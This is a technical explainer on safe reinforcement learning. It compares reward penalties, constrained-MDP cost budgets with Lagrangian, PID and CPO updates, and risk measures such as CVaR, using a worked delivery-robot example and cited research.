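# Penalties, cost budgets and runtime shields for keeping reinforcement-learning agents away from harmful actions

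## What it means to keep a learning agent away from harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings (the environment) and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo learned partly in this way, and engineers have since applied the method to driving, manufacturing, trading and medical treatment. On a road or a hospital ward, a bad trial can injure someone, and nothing in the basic method prevents it. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning study how an agent can learn a task, and then perform it, while harm stays within limits that its designers set.

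### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard mathematical model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write as (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states, or situations the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions it can take. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

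The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. For example, a wheeled robot's state must include its speed as well as its position, because both affect whether it can stop in time.

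Their example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back to recharge. Searching on a high battery never runs it flat, but searching on a low battery leaves it low with probability β and runs it flat with probability 1 − β, in which case a person has to rescue the robot. Each can earns a reward of 1 and each rescue a reward of −3, which is the only information the robot gets about how much its designers mind a rescue.

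Rewards add up to a return. Where a task breaks into separate runs, or episodes, such as one game or one delivery, the return can simply be the sum of the rewards in the episode. Where the task goes on indefinitely the sum could be infinite, so the usual definition discounts it:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward delayed by ten steps counts for about a third as much (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

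A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is a function π(a | s) that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state gives that action probability 1, but other policies choose at random. The environment is random too, so one policy can produce many different returns. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π), which is the average return over all this randomness.

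### Why learning leads into harm

Reinforcement learning is for cases where P and r are not known in advance. If they were, the agent could calculate a good policy without any trials. One simple method keeps a running average of the returns that followed each action in each state. With enough tries, each average approaches the true expected return. The agent must divide its tries between using the action with the best average so far (exploitation) and trying other actions in case their averages are wrong (exploration).

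An untrained agent has no useful averages, so its early behaviour is close to random. The can-collecting robot can discover that searching on a low battery is risky only by running flat. Because it runs flat only some of the time, it must do so repeatedly before its average reflects the real risk. Rare harm takes even longer to learn about. If an action causes an accident once in a thousand tries, the agent will probably take it hundreds of times before the first accident, and until then the action will look harmless in its records.

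In simulations, learning agents have caused harm both during training and after it. Könighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated drone to deliver packages across a grid while a second drone tried to collide with it. The reward was positive for a delivery, negative for a collision and slightly negative for every step. With no other protection, the drone eventually learned to avoid collisions, but only after many of them. In another grid, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course, in a direction that varied from cell to cell. The drone trained there without protection lost reward for its collisions, but it still settled on the shortest and narrowest path, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting a building.

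A collision in a simulator uses only computing time, but the same trial and error with real equipment would wreck it. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rules out a robot that learns quickly by crashing over and over. Irreversible damage also violates a mathematical assumption. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that conventional algorithms assume the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A robot at the bottom of a staircase with a broken wheel can't do that, so no later trial will correct the mistake.

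### Four meanings of "safe"

To limit harm, designers first need to measure it. Safe reinforcement learning usually adds a second signal to the Markov decision process, called the cost, and records it separately from the reward. A typical cost is 1 for each collision and 0 for every other step. A violation is one occurrence of the event that the designers want to prevent. Designers can then limit harm directly, for example by setting a maximum number of collisions, without first deciding how much reward would make up for a collision.

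A limit on cost can still take many forms. Bista calls it a common mistake to treat safety as a single concept and lists seven notions of it, and Wachi and colleagues compare seven ways of writing the constraint. The most important differences are whether the constraint limits the average amount of harm, limits the chance of any harm in an episode, or rules out every harmful step, and over what period it holds.

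Low expected harm is the most common of these in research. It requires the policy's expected total cost, C(π), to stay at or below a number d:

C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

The limit applies to the average cost over many episodes, so it doesn't cap the cost of any single episode. Suppose a warehouse accepts an average of 5 light scrapes per shift. A robot that scrapes a shelf five times every shift meets the limit, and so does one that works cleanly for nineteen shifts and then scrapes the shelves 100 times in the twentieth. If 50 scrapes in one shift are enough to bring a shelf down, the second robot does so one shift in twenty, even though both robots have the same expected cost. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) addresses this weakness by limiting the probability that total cost passes a threshold.

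Limits of that kind define safety in a second way, as a low probability of harm in each episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, requires the agent to stay within a set of safe states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk the designers accept. Such limits fit many real concerns better than an average does, but they are harder to compute with. A small error in the model of the environment can move enough probability across the threshold to make an acceptable policy unacceptable.

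Wachi and colleagues state that the probability of at least one violation (a visit to an unsafe state) in an episode is never greater than the expected number of violations. A designer who holds the expected number to 0.01 therefore also holds the probability to 0.01 or less. However, a low probability does not guarantee an equally low expected number. If a policy produces fifty violations in one episode out of every hundred and none in the others, its violation probability is 0.01 but its expected number of violations per episode is 0.5.

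If each violation has a cost of 1, the expected total cost equals the probability of a violation when an episode can contain at most one violation and the sum has no discount. Discounting makes the two differ, which is why Kushwaha and colleagues say only that a cost of 1 on failure makes the expected total "essentially" the (discounted) probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, a failure after 100 steps counts as 0.37 of a failure, so a limit on discounted cost allows more failures than its value suggests when failures tend to come late. Risk also accumulates over repeated use. If the probability of a violation is 0.01 per episode, the chance of at least one in a hundred independent episodes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

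A stricter requirement is that no harmful step ever occurs. Wachi and colleagues express this as a constraint that the cost of every step stay at or below its limit with probability 1. Kushwaha and colleagues give examples of limits that must not be exceeded even once: the torque on a robot's joints, the dose in a course of treatment, and the pressure in a chemical plant. The requirement is most realistic when the agent's own action determines whether harm occurs. It may be impossible to meet when others are moving too, and Könighofer and colleagues concede that a drone may have no way to rule out a collision with aircraft that fly erratically. The requirement also tends to reduce performance, because fewer policies are safe on every run than are safe on average.

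Finally, any of these limits may hold from the first training episode or only once training is over. Wachi and colleagues list eighteen algorithms that limit expected total cost while the agent learns by live interaction, and they record a theoretical guarantee of safety during training for only one. Of the eight they list for a fixed limit on every step, seven have such a guarantee. Each proof has its own assumptions, but researchers who work on average harm have mostly aimed at a safe final policy, while most work on step-by-step harm has also tried to make training safe.

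The meaning of "safe during training" also depends on the kind of limit used. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as requiring every policy the agent executes while learning to keep its expected total cost within the limit, and notes that individual episodes may still exceed it. Offline reinforcement learning avoids danger during training because the agent learns from a fixed set of past records and doesn't act in the real environment until training ends. Collecting those records may have been dangerous, though, and the finished policy still has to be safe in use.

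### Three places to intervene

Könighofer and colleagues divide safe reinforcement learning methods into three categories: engineering the reward, adding a second cost function, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime. A penalty subtracts reward for each unit of cost, which makes harmful behaviour less rewarding. A cost budget leaves the reward unchanged and caps the policy's expected total cost. A shield is a component outside the policy that blocks or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe before they reach the environment.

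### A delivery robot as a running example

A small example with invented numbers makes the three approaches easier to compare. In each episode, a delivery robot chooses once whether to take a short route, take a long route or stay where it is. A collision has cost 1, and everything else has cost 0.

| Choice | Return | Probability of collision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
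| Long route | 6 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a Markov decision process with one state, three actions and one step, so discounting has no effect. The return is the same whether or not the robot collides, so only the cost reflects the harm. Expected cost equals collision probability here because an episode contains at most one collision. The two would differ for the robot that scraped shelves.

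A policy for this robot consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. A robot that chooses between the two routes by tossing a fair coin, for example, has an expected return of 8 and an expected cost of 0.06.

Even if the designers know the table, the robot does not at the start of training. If it explores by picking each option equally often, 300 episodes will include about 100 trips on each route and, on average, 12 collisions. It also learns slowly about the smaller risk. After twenty trips on the long route, there is a two-in-three chance that it has not yet collided there, and the collision rate in its records for that route would then be zero.

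## Penalties: subtracting harm from the reward

A penalty changes only the number that the agent receives after each action. Instead of the reward r, the agent receives

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − w·c(s, a)

where c is the cost of the step and w is the penalty weight, a fixed amount of reward that the designers set before training. With w = 50, a step that earns 1 and causes one collision counts as −49. The rest of the learning method stays the same, but each collision now lowers the average return in the agent's records for the actions that led to it.

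If reward and cost have the same discount, a policy's expected penalised return is its expected return minus w times its expected cost:

J(π) − w·C(π)

The weight w is therefore the amount of reward that the designers would give up to avoid one unit of harm. At w = 50, a policy with a return of 10 and an expected harm of 0.1 units scores the same as a harmless policy with a return of 5.

### Solving the delivery robot

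For the delivery robot, the short route is worth 10 − 0.10w, the long route 6 − 0.02w, and staying put 0.

| Penalty weight | Short route | Long route | Stay put | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | Short route |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Tie between the routes |
| 100 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Long route |
| 300 | −20 | 0 | 0 | Tie between long route and staying put |
| 400 | −30 | −2 | 0 | Stay put |

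The two routes tie when 10 − 0.10w = 6 − 0.02w, which gives w = 50. The long route ties with staying put when 6 − 0.02w = 0, which gives w = 300. The short route is best when w is below 50, the long route is best when w is between 50 and 300, and staying put is best when w is above 300.

As the penalty weight rises, the best policy changes in jumps. Raising the weight from 49 to 51 cuts the collision rate from 10% to 2%, but raising it further to 299 changes nothing. No weight makes a 5% collision rate better for the robot than every other rate.

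These thresholds also depend on the delivery reward and the collision rates. If the designers double the reward for deliveries, the thresholds double to 100 and 600, and a robot with a weight of 80 switches from the long route to the short one even though the penalty hasn't changed. If the short route's true collision rate is 5% rather than 10%, the first threshold rises to about 133, so a weight of 100 produces the short route. That is the right choice if the designers consider a collision as bad as losing 100 units of reward, but if they chose 100 to get a collision rate of 2%, they get 5% instead.

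### Penalties and reward shaping

Engineers also often add terms to a reward to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. One form, potential-based shaping, looks very like a penalty but can't forbid anything. The designers give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′.

Suppose the aisle beside a fragile shelf has a potential of −50, every other place has a potential of 0, and there is no discount. The robot loses 50 when it enters the aisle and gains 50 when it leaves, so the net change is zero. With a discount, the added terms still cancel from one step to the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where Φ is the potential and s₀ is the starting state. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows in an appendix that shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same constant. The best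 policy therefore stays the best, a result that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. Shaping may steer an untrained robot away from the aisle for a while, but the robot will end up using the aisle if doing so earns it more reward.

A penalty is not returned when the robot leaves the aisle, so it can change which policy is best. Shaping can do the same by accident if an episode ends inside the aisle, because the robot never collects the 50 for leaving. Designers who want shaping to leave the best policy unchanged must therefore give final states a potential of 0. The terminology can mislead, as when *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) calls an ordinary weighted penalty a "reward shape method" and cites the 1999 paper for it.

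### Harm that comes late

Discounting shrinks a penalty just as it does a reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 50 that arrives 200 steps after the action counts as 50 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 6.7, when the agent chooses the action.

Suppose the delivery robot's collisions bend a shelf support, which gives way 200 steps later, and the designers record the cost only when the shelf falls. The robot still receives its delivery reward at once. The penalty weight needed to make the long route better than the short one then rises from 50 to about 373, and the weight needed to make staying put the best option rises from 300 to about 2,240.

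Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show in *Safe Value Functions* that the penalty needed can grow exponentially with the delay between the point of no return and the failure. They advise penalising the earlier of two linked events, which here means the collision rather than the fall of the shelf. The designers can do this only if they know that the collision leads to the fall. They could also raise the discount factor so that late harm counts for more, but this changes the task as well. If the agent loses a little reward at every safe step, a longer horizon adds up more of those losses, which can make an early failure that ends them more attractive.

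### How large a penalty is large enough

Some designers want the agent to avoid all avoidable harm, whatever the reward. They need a weight so large that no gain in reward can outweigh any extra harm. A rough upper bound on the weight needed is the most reward any policy could gain through harm, divided by the smallest extra harm a policy could do. The delivery robot can gain at most 10, and the smallest extra harm is 0.02, so any weight above 10 / 0.02 = 500 is enough. The exact threshold is 300, because the long route, which adds 0.02 of harm, gains only 6.

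Published bounds have the same form but estimate the two quantities from general features of the environment. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, take the case in which each action always has the same result in a given state. Some states in such a world are not yet harmful but can no longer be saved, like that of a car too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. The bound requires that harm follow within H steps of entering such a state. After a violation, the agent stays in the failed state and pays a penalty k at every step for ever. The optimal policy then always takes a safe action where one exists, provided that

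k > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. The proof compares two extremes. An agent that takes an unsafe action earns at most r_max per step for H steps and then −k per step for ever. An agent that takes a safe action can go on earning at least r_min per step for ever. The condition on k makes the worst safe future better than the best unsafe one.

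With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, k must exceed about 0.106. Discounted and summed over all later steps, this equals a single penalty of about 10.6 at the moment of failure. If harm can take 200 steps to follow, the equivalent single penalty is about 646.

Massiani and colleagues prove a similar result for a penalty subtracted once, when the agent fails. They also assume an environment without randomness and an upper limit on the time between the point of no return and the failure. If the penalty is above some finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state where that is possible, and it collects as much reward as the best policy that never fails. In theory, then, designers only need to make the penalty large enough.

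The threshold depends heavily on how the designers write the ordinary reward. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6:

- With a reward of 1 at the target point and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero was enough.
- With a reward of 1 for any position near the target, whatever the satellite's speed, the penalty had to reach 111. A satellite that was moving too fast to be saved could still collect reward on its way past.
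- With charges for high speed and for using the thruster, the penalty had to reach 136, because some safe manoeuvres now lost reward.

Randomness makes the problem harder, since even a careful agent may fail. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, therefore define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible from every state. They consider undiscounted tasks that always end, in which every unsafe state ends the episode. Their bound, the Minmax penalty, is the smaller of r_min and

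(r_min − r_max) × D / K

If the reward for an unsafe ending is below this number, every optimal policy is safe. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish. K, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, there is a largest difference between their chances of a safe ending from the same starting state, and K is the smallest of these differences across all pairs.

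The delivery robot always finishes in one step, so D = 1. Its chances of a safe ending are 0.90, 0.98 and 1, so K = 0.02. With rewards between 0 and 10, the reward for a collision, which replaces the delivery reward, must fall below −500. The robot already switches to staying put at −294, which corresponds to the weight of 300 in the table, so the bound is sufficient here but stricter than necessary. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any milder penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe. The robot is a counterexample, since staying put is already optimal at −400. Taken literally, the definition of K also makes K zero whenever two different policies are equally safe from every state, as could happen in a warehouse with two equally safe routes, and the bound then doesn't apply.

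Random policies raise a related difficulty, because they can take a harmful action with arbitrarily small probability. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an agent that can ask for oversight and a human who can oversee it, where both asking and overseeing reduce reward. Its proof that a finite penalty suffices assumes that every unsafe policy has at least some minimum probability η of a violation. The smaller η is, the larger the penalty must be. The delivery robot example doesn't need this assumption. If the robot takes the long route once in a million episodes and otherwise stays put, it adds very little harm but also gains very little reward, so at any weight above 300 this policy is still worse than never moving.

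Designers may not want a penalty that is sufficient in this sense. The robot's only harmless choice is to stay put, so a sufficient penalty produces a robot that delivers nothing. Massiani and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever chance events make failure impossible to rule out, and they suggest limiting the risk in such cases instead of trying to remove it.

### Why a sufficient penalty can fail in training

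All these bounds describe the optimal policy, but a real agent has to find that policy by trial and error, and it learns about a penalty only by incurring it. Suppose the designers set w = 400, which makes staying put the best choice. The long route then gives the robot a reward of 6 on most trips and −394 on the one trip in fifty that ends in a collision, for an average of −2. Until its first collision, however, the average reward the robot has observed on that route is 6.

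The noise makes small differences hard to detect, because the robot learns about the penalty only from collisions, which are rare. At w = 400, the penalised return on the long route has a standard deviation of 56. To bring the typical error in the average down to 1, which is half the gap between −2 and 0, the robot needs about 3,100 trips and will have about 63 collisions on the way. A larger weight widens the gap, so at w = 3,000 the robot needs about 240 trips, with about five collisions, to bring the error down to half the gap. Raising the weight further hardly helps, because the number of trips never falls below about 200.

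Bad luck can also deter an agent from a task it should attempt. At w = 100, the long route is worth 4 and is the best choice. But if exactly one of the first ten trips ends in a collision, the route's average falls to −4, which is worse than staying put. The chance of at least one collision in ten trips is about 18%. A robot that seldom explores may then give up on the long route, and if it stays put, it makes no new trips that could correct the average.

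The proof by Massiani and colleagues may not extend to agents that use neural networks, because it depends on the penalty leaving the values of safe states unchanged. A network uses the same parameters to estimate the values of safe and unsafe states, so a very large penalty on unsafe states can distort the estimates for safe ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for such agents, and they warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems.

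Small experiments show the same trade-off. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents on a grid where the agent must reach a goal without entering lava, and where a random action replaces the agent's own with probability 0.25. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and the penalty for lava ranged from 0 to 5. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones lengthened training. Thomas and colleagues found that a larger penalty led to substantially fewer violations, but reward rose more slowly.

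Both groups then tried to set the penalty automatically. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues uses their formula to recalculate it from the rewards seen so far. It also trains neural networks to predict the results of actions and adds ten-step imagined sequences to the training data, so that the agent can be penalized for some predicted failures before they occur. On four simulated walking and running tasks, with five runs per algorithm, it achieved returns similar to or better than those of algorithms without such a model, with a fraction of their violations. But the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm as they ran it. The proof uses the worst case among the possible predictions, and they used the average because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

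Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the penalty without a predictive model. Their agent tracks its highest and lowest estimates of future return and uses the difference between them as the penalty for an unsafe state. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, with the episode ending at the first collision. Over ten runs, the agent failed far less often than one with a penalty of 1 and two algorithms with a cost budget of zero, but its returns were lower.

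### Evidence on choosing a fixed weight

The best-known demonstration of how much the penalty weight matters is a 2017 experiment by Achiam and colleagues. In their Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but incurs a cost whenever it leaves a safe zone narrower than the circle. They trained policies with fixed weights of 1, 5 and 50, using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The cost used in training also included a learned estimate of the chance of leaving the zone soon.

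With a weight of 1, the robot maximised reward but incurred what the authors call "massive constraint costs". With a weight of 5, it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward. The authors contrast these fixed weights with their own algorithm, which adjusts the weight during training. The result shows that the useful range can be narrow and hard to guess, but a fixed weight between 1 and 5 might still work in Ant-Circle, since the authors tried none in that range.

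In a wider sweep in 2023, Hu and colleagues tested eight penalty weights from 0.00001 to 100, each ten times the previous one. They used five simulated robots, with a limit of 0.4 on the average torque per motor, and ran each setting five times. Weights of 0.1 or less often led to higher reward and more violation of the limit, while weights of 1 or more usually led to less of both. No single weight suited all five robots.

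However, their training method makes this result harder to interpret. It combined a reinforcement-learning agent with an evolving population of policies, and only the agent's reward included the penalty. The policies in the population were selected on reward alone, yet the agent learned largely from their experience. At the higher weights, violations sometimes fell early in training and then rose again, which Hu and colleagues attribute to this conflict. The sweep is therefore better evidence for the general trade-off between reward and harm than for any claim about how finely a designer must tune an ordinary penalty.

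Tuning is also slow, since each new weight means another round of training. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) train an agent to adjust the output of a simulated nuclear plant to follow demand while respecting two temperature limits. With fixed penalties, a designer would have to find two weights that work together. A single run of the detailed plant simulator takes days of computing. The researchers used a faster approximate model for training, but they still let the algorithm adjust the weights itself.

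### The case for penalties

Despite these difficulties, a penalty is the easiest of the three methods to apply. It works with any algorithm that learns from reward. Achiam and colleagues trained their fixed-weight agents with TRPO by changing only the reward, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues added their penalty to TRPO and Q-learning, a much simpler method that keeps a table of values. Designers need a way to detect harm when it happens, but they don't need a model of how actions lead to it. After training, the agent runs with no extra checks or computation.

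Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that designers should improve the reward instead of adding a separate cost and a new learning objective, partly because a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward. This difficulty is a weak argument against cost budgets, since the method Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose also needs someone to identify the unsafe states. The advantage of a penalty is that it doesn't require changing the learning algorithm.

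Penalties work best when the harm has a known value in the same units as the reward. If the delivery robot's returns are profits in euros and each collision leads to an €80 repair bill, w can be set to 80 without tuning. The short route is worth €2 per episode after repairs and the long route €4.40, so the penalised agent takes the long route, as its owner would.

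## Budgets: capping expected harm separately

With a cost budget, designers leave the reward as it is and choose a number d. The agent's problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the policy's expected return and C(π) is its expected total cost. This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and researchers usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for its theory. A problem can have several budgets, each with its own cost, such as one for collisions and one for motor wear. A policy is feasible if it keeps within all of them.

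Instead of a price for each collision, the designers set the number of collisions that they will accept on average.

### The linear program

If the designers know the transition probabilities and there are not too many states, they can find the best policy exactly with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under limits on other weighted sums. The unknowns in the program are visit counts. For each state s and action a, x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent takes a in s, with later visits discounted:

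x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Expected return is then the sum of x(s, a)·r(s, a) over all states and actions, and expected cost is the sum of x(s, a)·c(s, a). Both are linear in the visit counts but not in the policy's action probabilities, because changing an early action can change the chance of reaching later states.

Visit counts can't be negative, and they must also fit the environment. If μ(s′) is the probability that an episode starts in state s′, then every state must satisfy

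Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

The left side is the number of visits to s′, and the right side is the number of episodes that start there plus the arrivals from other states. The budget adds one more condition, Σ x(s, a)·c(s, a) ≤ d. Once the program has found the best visit counts, the policy π(a | s) is x(s, a) divided by all visits to s. With a single budget, if any policy is feasible, some optimal policy chooses at random in at most one state.

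### Solving the delivery robot

The delivery robot has one state and acts once per episode, so its visit counts are the probabilities of its three choices. Suppose the designers set the budget d = 0.05. Always taking the short route has an expected cost of 0.10, which exceeds the budget. Always taking the long route has an expected cost of 0.02, which leaves 0.03 unused. Moving an episode from the long route to the short one adds 0.08 in expected cost and 4 in return, so the robot can do this in 0.03 / 0.08 = 37.5% of episodes. The best policy takes the short route with probability 0.375 and the long route otherwise, for an expected return of 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 6 = 7.5.

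| Budget d | Best policy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay put | 0 |
| 0.01 | Long route half the time, otherwise stay put | 3 |
| 0.02 | Long route | 6 |
| 0.05 | Short route 37.5% of the time, otherwise long route | 7.5 |
| 0.10 or more | Short route | 10 |

The budget of 0.05 holds only on average. In 1,000 episodes, the robot makes about 375 short trips with 37.5 collisions and 625 long trips with 12.5 collisions. Anyone near the short route during a short trip faces a 10% risk of a collision, twice the budget. If the designers would never accept a 10% risk, they need to forbid the short route or use a different kind of budget.

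Changing the reward doesn't change this policy. Doubling the delivery reward, for example, only doubles the return to 15, whereas with a fixed penalty weight it could have changed the route. If the short route's true collision rate turns out to be 5%, the best policy is to take it every time, and the average is still 0.05.

However, a budget can be impossible to meet. If the robot had to make a delivery in every episode, every policy would have an expected cost of at least 0.02, so none could meet a budget of 0.01.

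### The Lagrangian method

The linear program requires known probabilities and a separate variable for every state and action. A robot whose joints can take any angle has infinitely many states, so researchers need methods that learn from sampled episodes. The most common is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the budget with a penalty weight that changes during training. The weight is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the quantity to optimise is

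L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Training repeats three steps:

1. **Policy update.** The algorithm holds λ fixed and improves the policy as if the reward were r − λc.
2. **Cost estimate.** It averages the total cost of a batch of episodes to estimate C(π).
3. **Multiplier update.** It replaces λ with max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a step size. The multiplier rises when cost is over budget, falls when cost is under budget, and never drops below zero.

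Implementations often use one batch of episodes for both the policy update and the cost estimate. The algorithm in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) does this, so each multiplier update uses the cost of the previous policy.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with λ = 0 and η = 100, always chooses the best route for the current λ, and takes the short route in a tie. On the short route its cost is 0.05 over budget, so λ rises by 5 at each update. After eleven updates λ is 55 and the robot switches to the long route. Its cost is now 0.03 under budget, so λ falls by 3 at each update until it is below 50 and the robot switches back.

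The cycle repeats indefinitely. In every eight updates, the robot takes the short route for three and the long route for five, so over training it averages exactly the optimal 37.5% on the short route. But no single policy in the cycle is optimal, and if the designers stop training at the wrong moment, they get a robot that always takes the short route. A policy that changes gradually can settle on a mixture of the two routes, though it can also swing back and forth for a different reason.

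### Why the multiplier overshoots

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the swings with ideas from control engineering. The ordinary update adds up all past differences between cost and budget, so λ keeps growing as long as cost is over budget, even if cost is already falling fast. When cost reaches the budget, λ is at its peak, so the policy keeps lowering cost and gives up more reward than it needs to. λ then starts to fall, but by the time it is low enough for the policy to pursue reward again, it is too low to keep cost within the budget, and cost rises past the limit.

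Mathematically, the cost and the multiplier behave like a weight on a spring, which moves fastest as it passes its resting point. The two oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, and Stooke and colleagues saw this pattern throughout a training run with a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200. Under suitable conditions the oscillations die out, but the agent repeatedly exceeds its budget first.

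Adjusting the step size reduces one problem but worsens another. Proofs that the method converges assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, but a slow multiplier leaves the agent over budget for a long time at the start. With batches of 1,000 episodes and η = 100, the delivery robot has about 1,100 collisions before it first leaves the short route. With η = 10, it has about 10,100.

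The algorithm also cannot avoid the delay by directly calculating the best multiplier for the current policy. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that this multiplier is zero whenever the policy is under budget and the largest permitted value whenever it is over, so an algorithm that used it would jump between no penalty and the maximum penalty.

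### A controller for the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues replace the ordinary update with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a design that engineers use widely in machinery. Writing g for the current excess C(π) − d, the multiplier becomes

λ = max(0, K_P·g + K_I·(sum of past g) + K_D·(increase in g))

Each of the three constants K sets the strength of one term. The integral term is the ordinary multiplier update. The proportional term depends only on the present excess, so it acts at once when cost goes over budget and disappears when cost returns to budget. The derivative term responds to rising cost, even when cost is under budget, and is zero when cost is level or falling.

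Suppose the delivery robot's cost falls from 0.10 to 0.06 between two updates, with a budget of 0.05. The ordinary update still raises λ because the cost is 0.01 over budget. Under the PID rule, the derivative term is zero because the cost is falling, and the proportional term shrinks to a fifth, so the penalty can fall before the cost reaches the budget.

In the four-legged robot example, the new controller damped the swings and greatly reduced violations. But designers must now choose three constants instead of one step size, and Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may be prone to instability.

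### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in the 2017 paper that also tested fixed penalties, doesn't wait for a multiplier to build up. It checks the budget inside every policy update:

1. The agent runs the current policy πₖ and records rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm estimates two advantages for each action. The reward advantage A(s, a) is how much more return the action brings than the policy's average choice in that state, and the cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the same for cost.
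3. Among policies close to πₖ, it chooses the one with the highest expected reward advantage whose predicted cost is within budget.

The prediction in the third step is

C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

where the expectation covers the states that the old policy visits and the actions that the new policy would choose there. The set of nearby policies is the trust region. To define it, the algorithm limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to a small number δ. If no nearby policy meets the budget, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces cost.

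The trust region is necessary because the new policy will visit different states from the old one, which makes the predicted cost slightly wrong. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the error. After an update, the true cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. This limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε, so an ε of only 0.05 allows a cost 70 above the budget. A stricter version of the update would keep every policy within budget if the first one was, but its steps are too small to be useful when γ is close to 1. The guarantee also assumes accurate estimates of the advantages, which a neural network trained on a finite batch can't ensure.

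### What a budget means for a single episode

Besides leaving single episodes uncapped, a limit on expected total cost gives the agent no reason to become more careful after an accident. Under mild conditions, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, so unless the designers include past harm in the state, the agent behaves the same way after five collisions as after none. Other forms of budget say more about single episodes:

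| What the budget limits | What it means for one episode |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | No limit |
| Probability that total cost exceeds L | Cost stays within L with at least the chosen probability, and has no limit otherwise |
| Average total cost in the worst episodes | Cost can exceed the limit, but only in a chosen share of episodes, whose average is also limited |
| Expected future cost from every state | No limit on the actual cost, but no state from which the expected cost is too high |
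| Total cost, with certainty | Cost never exceeds the limit |
| Cost of each step, with certainty | No step exceeds its limit |

The average of the worst cases is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The two warehouse robots both average 5 scrapes per shift, but one has 5 in every shift and the other has 100 in every twentieth shift. In the worst 5% of shifts, the first robot averages 5 scrapes and the second averages 100, so a CVaR limit of 20 on those shifts excludes the second robot. A rule that no more than 5% of shifts may exceed 20 scrapes would allow it, even if each of its bad shifts had 1,000 scrapes.

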